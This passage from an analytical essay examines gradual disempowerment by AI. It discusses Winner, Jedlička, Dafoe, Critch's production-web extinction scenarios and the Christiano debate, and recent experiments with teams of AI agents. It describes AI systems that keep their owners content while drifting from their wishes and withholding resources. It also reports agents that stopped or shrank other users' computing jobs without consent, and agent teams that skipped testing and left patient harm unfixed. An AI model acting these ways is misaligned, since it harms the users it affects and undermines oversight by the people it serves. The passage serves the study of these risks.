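Winner's last chapter gives a reason to be wary of AI delegates. He retells the part of *Frankenstein* in which Victor agrees to build a companion for his creature if the two will leave human society alone, then realises that the companion will not have agreed to the bargain. Winner presents the plan as a technological cure for a problem that technology had caused. An AI delegate raises a similar worry, because people would have to trust it on the matters they could not follow themselves.

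### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, decide who is to blame and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers and other creative workers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Skilled professionals may be the next to lose their jobs, and they could be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and AI regulations.

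Jedlička adds that people may react to a technology before it exists. Many writers expect a technological singularity, a threshold at which AI development brings sudden and profound change. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that this expectation causes and that might delay or prevent the technology.

The complaint about missing resistance goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. They also discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

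The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't account for the order of events. If the first wave of people lose their jobs before a government has automated its police, any action against them will depend on officers whose own relatives may be out of work. The tobacco example also partly counts against the argument, because many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the industry's campaign.

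Jedlička makes a good case that resistance is likely, but a much weaker one that it would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also accepts that a government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. His argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

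Jedlička attributes the gaps in these scenarios to technological determinism, and cites Winner's book for the view that technology develops more or less autonomously and overpowers society. The citation is fair if it is only a pointer to a discussion of that view, but misleading if it implies that Winner held it, since he was not a strict determinist. Winner pointed out that Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine in antiquity and it remained a toy, which supports Jedlička's own claim that societies help decide what becomes of an invention.

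Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Winner had already quoted a version of this, that a new device "merely opens a door." He remarked that writers generally offered such statements as reassurance that society was free to choose, but he did not find it reassuring. The last Skolt herders on skis had far less choice about adopting snowmobiles than the first buyers did.

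## Is competition, rather than drift, what takes control away?

Competition from neighbours with machines helped push those last herders to give up their skis. Several writers on AI give this kind of pressure a central role. In their accounts, rivals keep choosing whatever helps them win, and anyone who chooses differently falls behind.

### Determinism through rivalry

In a 2015 article that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Allan Dafoe tries to defend technological determinism against its critics. He complains that scholars mostly use "determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He uses the word for a family of claims that stress technology's own tendencies or its power to shape society, and a reader can accept some of these without the rest.

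Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending largely on the scale they study. Someone who studies how a few companies settled on one fluorescent lamp will find bargaining and accident, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries is more likely to find them converging.

Dafoe explains the convergence through what he calls military-economic adaptationism. States and firms compete, and those that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to beat those that don't. The losers copy the winners or decline. The pressure to adopt can come from competition alone, without any push from the technology itself. He treats this as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which is also compatible with the milder forms of constructivism.

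Rivalry also gives a reason why modernising countries rebuilt their institutions in advance, which Winner noticed but did not really explain. Their governments had seen what industrial powers could do to countries without industry. Dotson cites Dafoe's article, alongside *Autonomous Technology*, for its account of how people come to believe that they cannot avoid a technology. The article is therefore a thin link between Winner's readers and the writers on gradual disempowerment.

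Competition takes control away most effectively where those that fall behind do not survive. A company can go bankrupt within a year or two, but states rarely disappear, and weak ones can last for centuries.

### Risk without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought a similar idea into AI policy. Analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system fails, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment around a technology. They ask, for example, whether AI creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, and whether it makes competition look more winner-take-all. Competition also affects how carefully people build AI.

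GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary from the research centre that Dafoe then directed, uses nuclear deterrence as an example of an area that the old division fits badly. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, both sides might be more willing to fire first in a crisis, even if every system worked and nobody wanted a war. The mobilisation of 1914 was partly like this. The trains ran as planned, but each general staff feared that the other side's armies would be ready first.

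Structural risk is hard to separate from accidents and misuse, since incentives contribute to those too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important will give the category vague boundaries.

Calling a risk "structural" can also excuse the people involved. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "accident" still leaves room for blame, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Winner's complaint that large systems give everyone an excuse applies here too, because a company that cuts its safety testing to keep up with a rival has still chosen to do so.

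### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. The stories all involve a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

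Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route, and different people can take the front. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone. He suspects that, similarly, on some paths to catastrophe, fixing or shutting down a particular AI system might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

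His main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Technology companies use it to sell management software, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use the software fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, start trading mainly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. One of the companies then develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

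At first people do well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no paper trail. Lawyers can't easily show harm, because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers benefit, and they do. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

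Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries attract the companies with looser rules. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Critch explains the shared ending by treating competition as a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a room at one temperature. If one company's board refuses to automate, competitors take its customers, and if a regulator bans one supplier's software, companies buy another's.

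The variants illustrate this robustness but can't be evidence for it, since Critch wrote the same ending for all of them. The argument depends on whether readers find the market pressure realistic.

Another of his stories is relevant to whether having people inside a system makes it safer. Two countries deter each other with AI systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human operators have orders to retaliate when a system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. The operators are in much the same position as the Kaiser in 1914.

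Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad. He cites research on industries that raced to the top on safety, or to the middle, and a proposal for market-like competition among providers of regulation. In a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell again used the production web, this time to illustrate harm for which no single creator is accountable.

### Christiano's objection

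In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. If each company's AI serves its owners, the company can automate as fully, trade with the same partners and produce as efficiently as any other, then hand the proceeds to people who want food and clean air. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners never benefit. Christiano argued that the AI systems must be misaligned with the people they work for, so solving that problem would be enough to prevent this particular catastrophe.

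Christiano also thought that looking after people costs too little for competition to eliminate it. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, and one owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, which makes his point slightly stronger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by only about a third.

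Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to manage without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

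Christiano didn't accept that this was an aligned system under pressure. He considered it a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent, because it keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want, and won't return their resources when they ask.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders what would happen without one. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that rival societies would give up control step by step until humanity died out at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover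 by a single power.

Critch and Christiano moved closer to agreement. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they were broadly on the same page. But they never agreed on how much a company gains by neglecting people. Critch expected the most production-minded parts of rival societies to cooperate with each other and overwhelm the rest. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones, since firms that gave their methods away would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. That gives companies a reason to trade, but it doesn't obviously lead them to abandon their owners.

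Christiano is right that the story as written works only if the companies fail their own shareholders. But his argument covers only shareholders. The many people who own no shares could still suffer from the loss of implicit alignment, even if every company served its owners perfectly. Christiano pointed out that taxes already move a great deal of money from people who save to people who don't, but Kulveit and colleagues' worry about relying on redistribution applies here too. Owners are also less safe than Christiano's objection implies. Another commenter noted that a company can raise its share price by harming the society its shareholders live in.

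### What foresight can do

Winner thought people lose control partly because they don't look ahead. Since drift has no particular direction, a society that saw a bad result coming could, in principle, avoid it.

Foresight helps much less against competition than against drift. Every director in the production web could predict the outcome and still automate, because a company that held back alone would lose its customers without preventing that outcome. Winner's idea of going a week without a technology has the same problem. A company that disconnected its management software for a week would learn a lot, but it would lose orders to competitors.

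Winner says little about competition. He mentions in passing that two defence systems can justify each other's growth, but he is more interested in how managers use a rival to get money. His snowmobile case could have supported a fuller account. A Skolt herder who had foreseen the wild reindeer, the debts and the inequality in 1963 would probably have bought a snowmobile anyway, because his neighbours' machines would change the herding whether he had one or not. Better forecasts would have helped only if the herders had also agreed to limit the machines and found some way to hold one another to it. Such an agreement would have been hard to get because the wealthiest herders were gaining from the change.

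So competition was already at work in Winner's best example of drift, and he gave it too little weight. But his emphasis on foresight still matters, because people can hardly negotiate to prevent something they haven't seen coming. Laws and customers also partly determine what competition favours. If a court makes a company pay for every injury its product causes, making the product safer may be the company's cheapest strategy.

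### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test what happens when AI agents work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and shared the same goals.

One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'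 programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the models, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

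Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. This raised the score about 32 points above the ordinary team's.

The explanation held up less well on a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between views and accuracy. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. In the sepsis analysis, another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed and fixed harm, and the researchers told it beforehand how each program had performed. It had to quote evidence, but knowing the results could still have influenced its judgements.

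The agents in this experiment weren't competing, so competition can't explain what went wrong. The failure more closely resembles the bombing of North Vietnam, where nobody checked the overall result. The failure also wasn't agent-agnostic in Critch's sense, because replacing Mythos Preview with Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task nearly closed the gap.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to the conditions Critch describes, because each of their agents worked for a different person and the people's interests partly conflicted. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a team of separate agents, able to message one another, with a single coordinator serving everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

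| What the users shared | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
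| A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About half as often as the coordinator | |

Some of the agents behaved like ruthless competitors. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

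But much of the damage came from ordinary bad coordination. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents placing group orders often checked out before reading a message with someone's request. Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed about 46%. In the clinic, stricter instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, well above the coordinator's.

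These remedies needed someone who could set the rules for everyone. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own don't always have a team lead, and rival companies and governments have no common manager. A single coordinator for all of them would also concentrate a great deal of power in whoever controlled it.

Neither experiment includes selection. Agents didn't go bankrupt if they did badly or start the next run with more resources if they did well, so the results can't show whether competition removes human control over time. An earlier study by Shen and others, which Paliskara and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that simulated consulting and software firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. If the same is true of real firms, customers and investors will tend to favour the less aligned arrangement, even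 if none of them wants misalignment.
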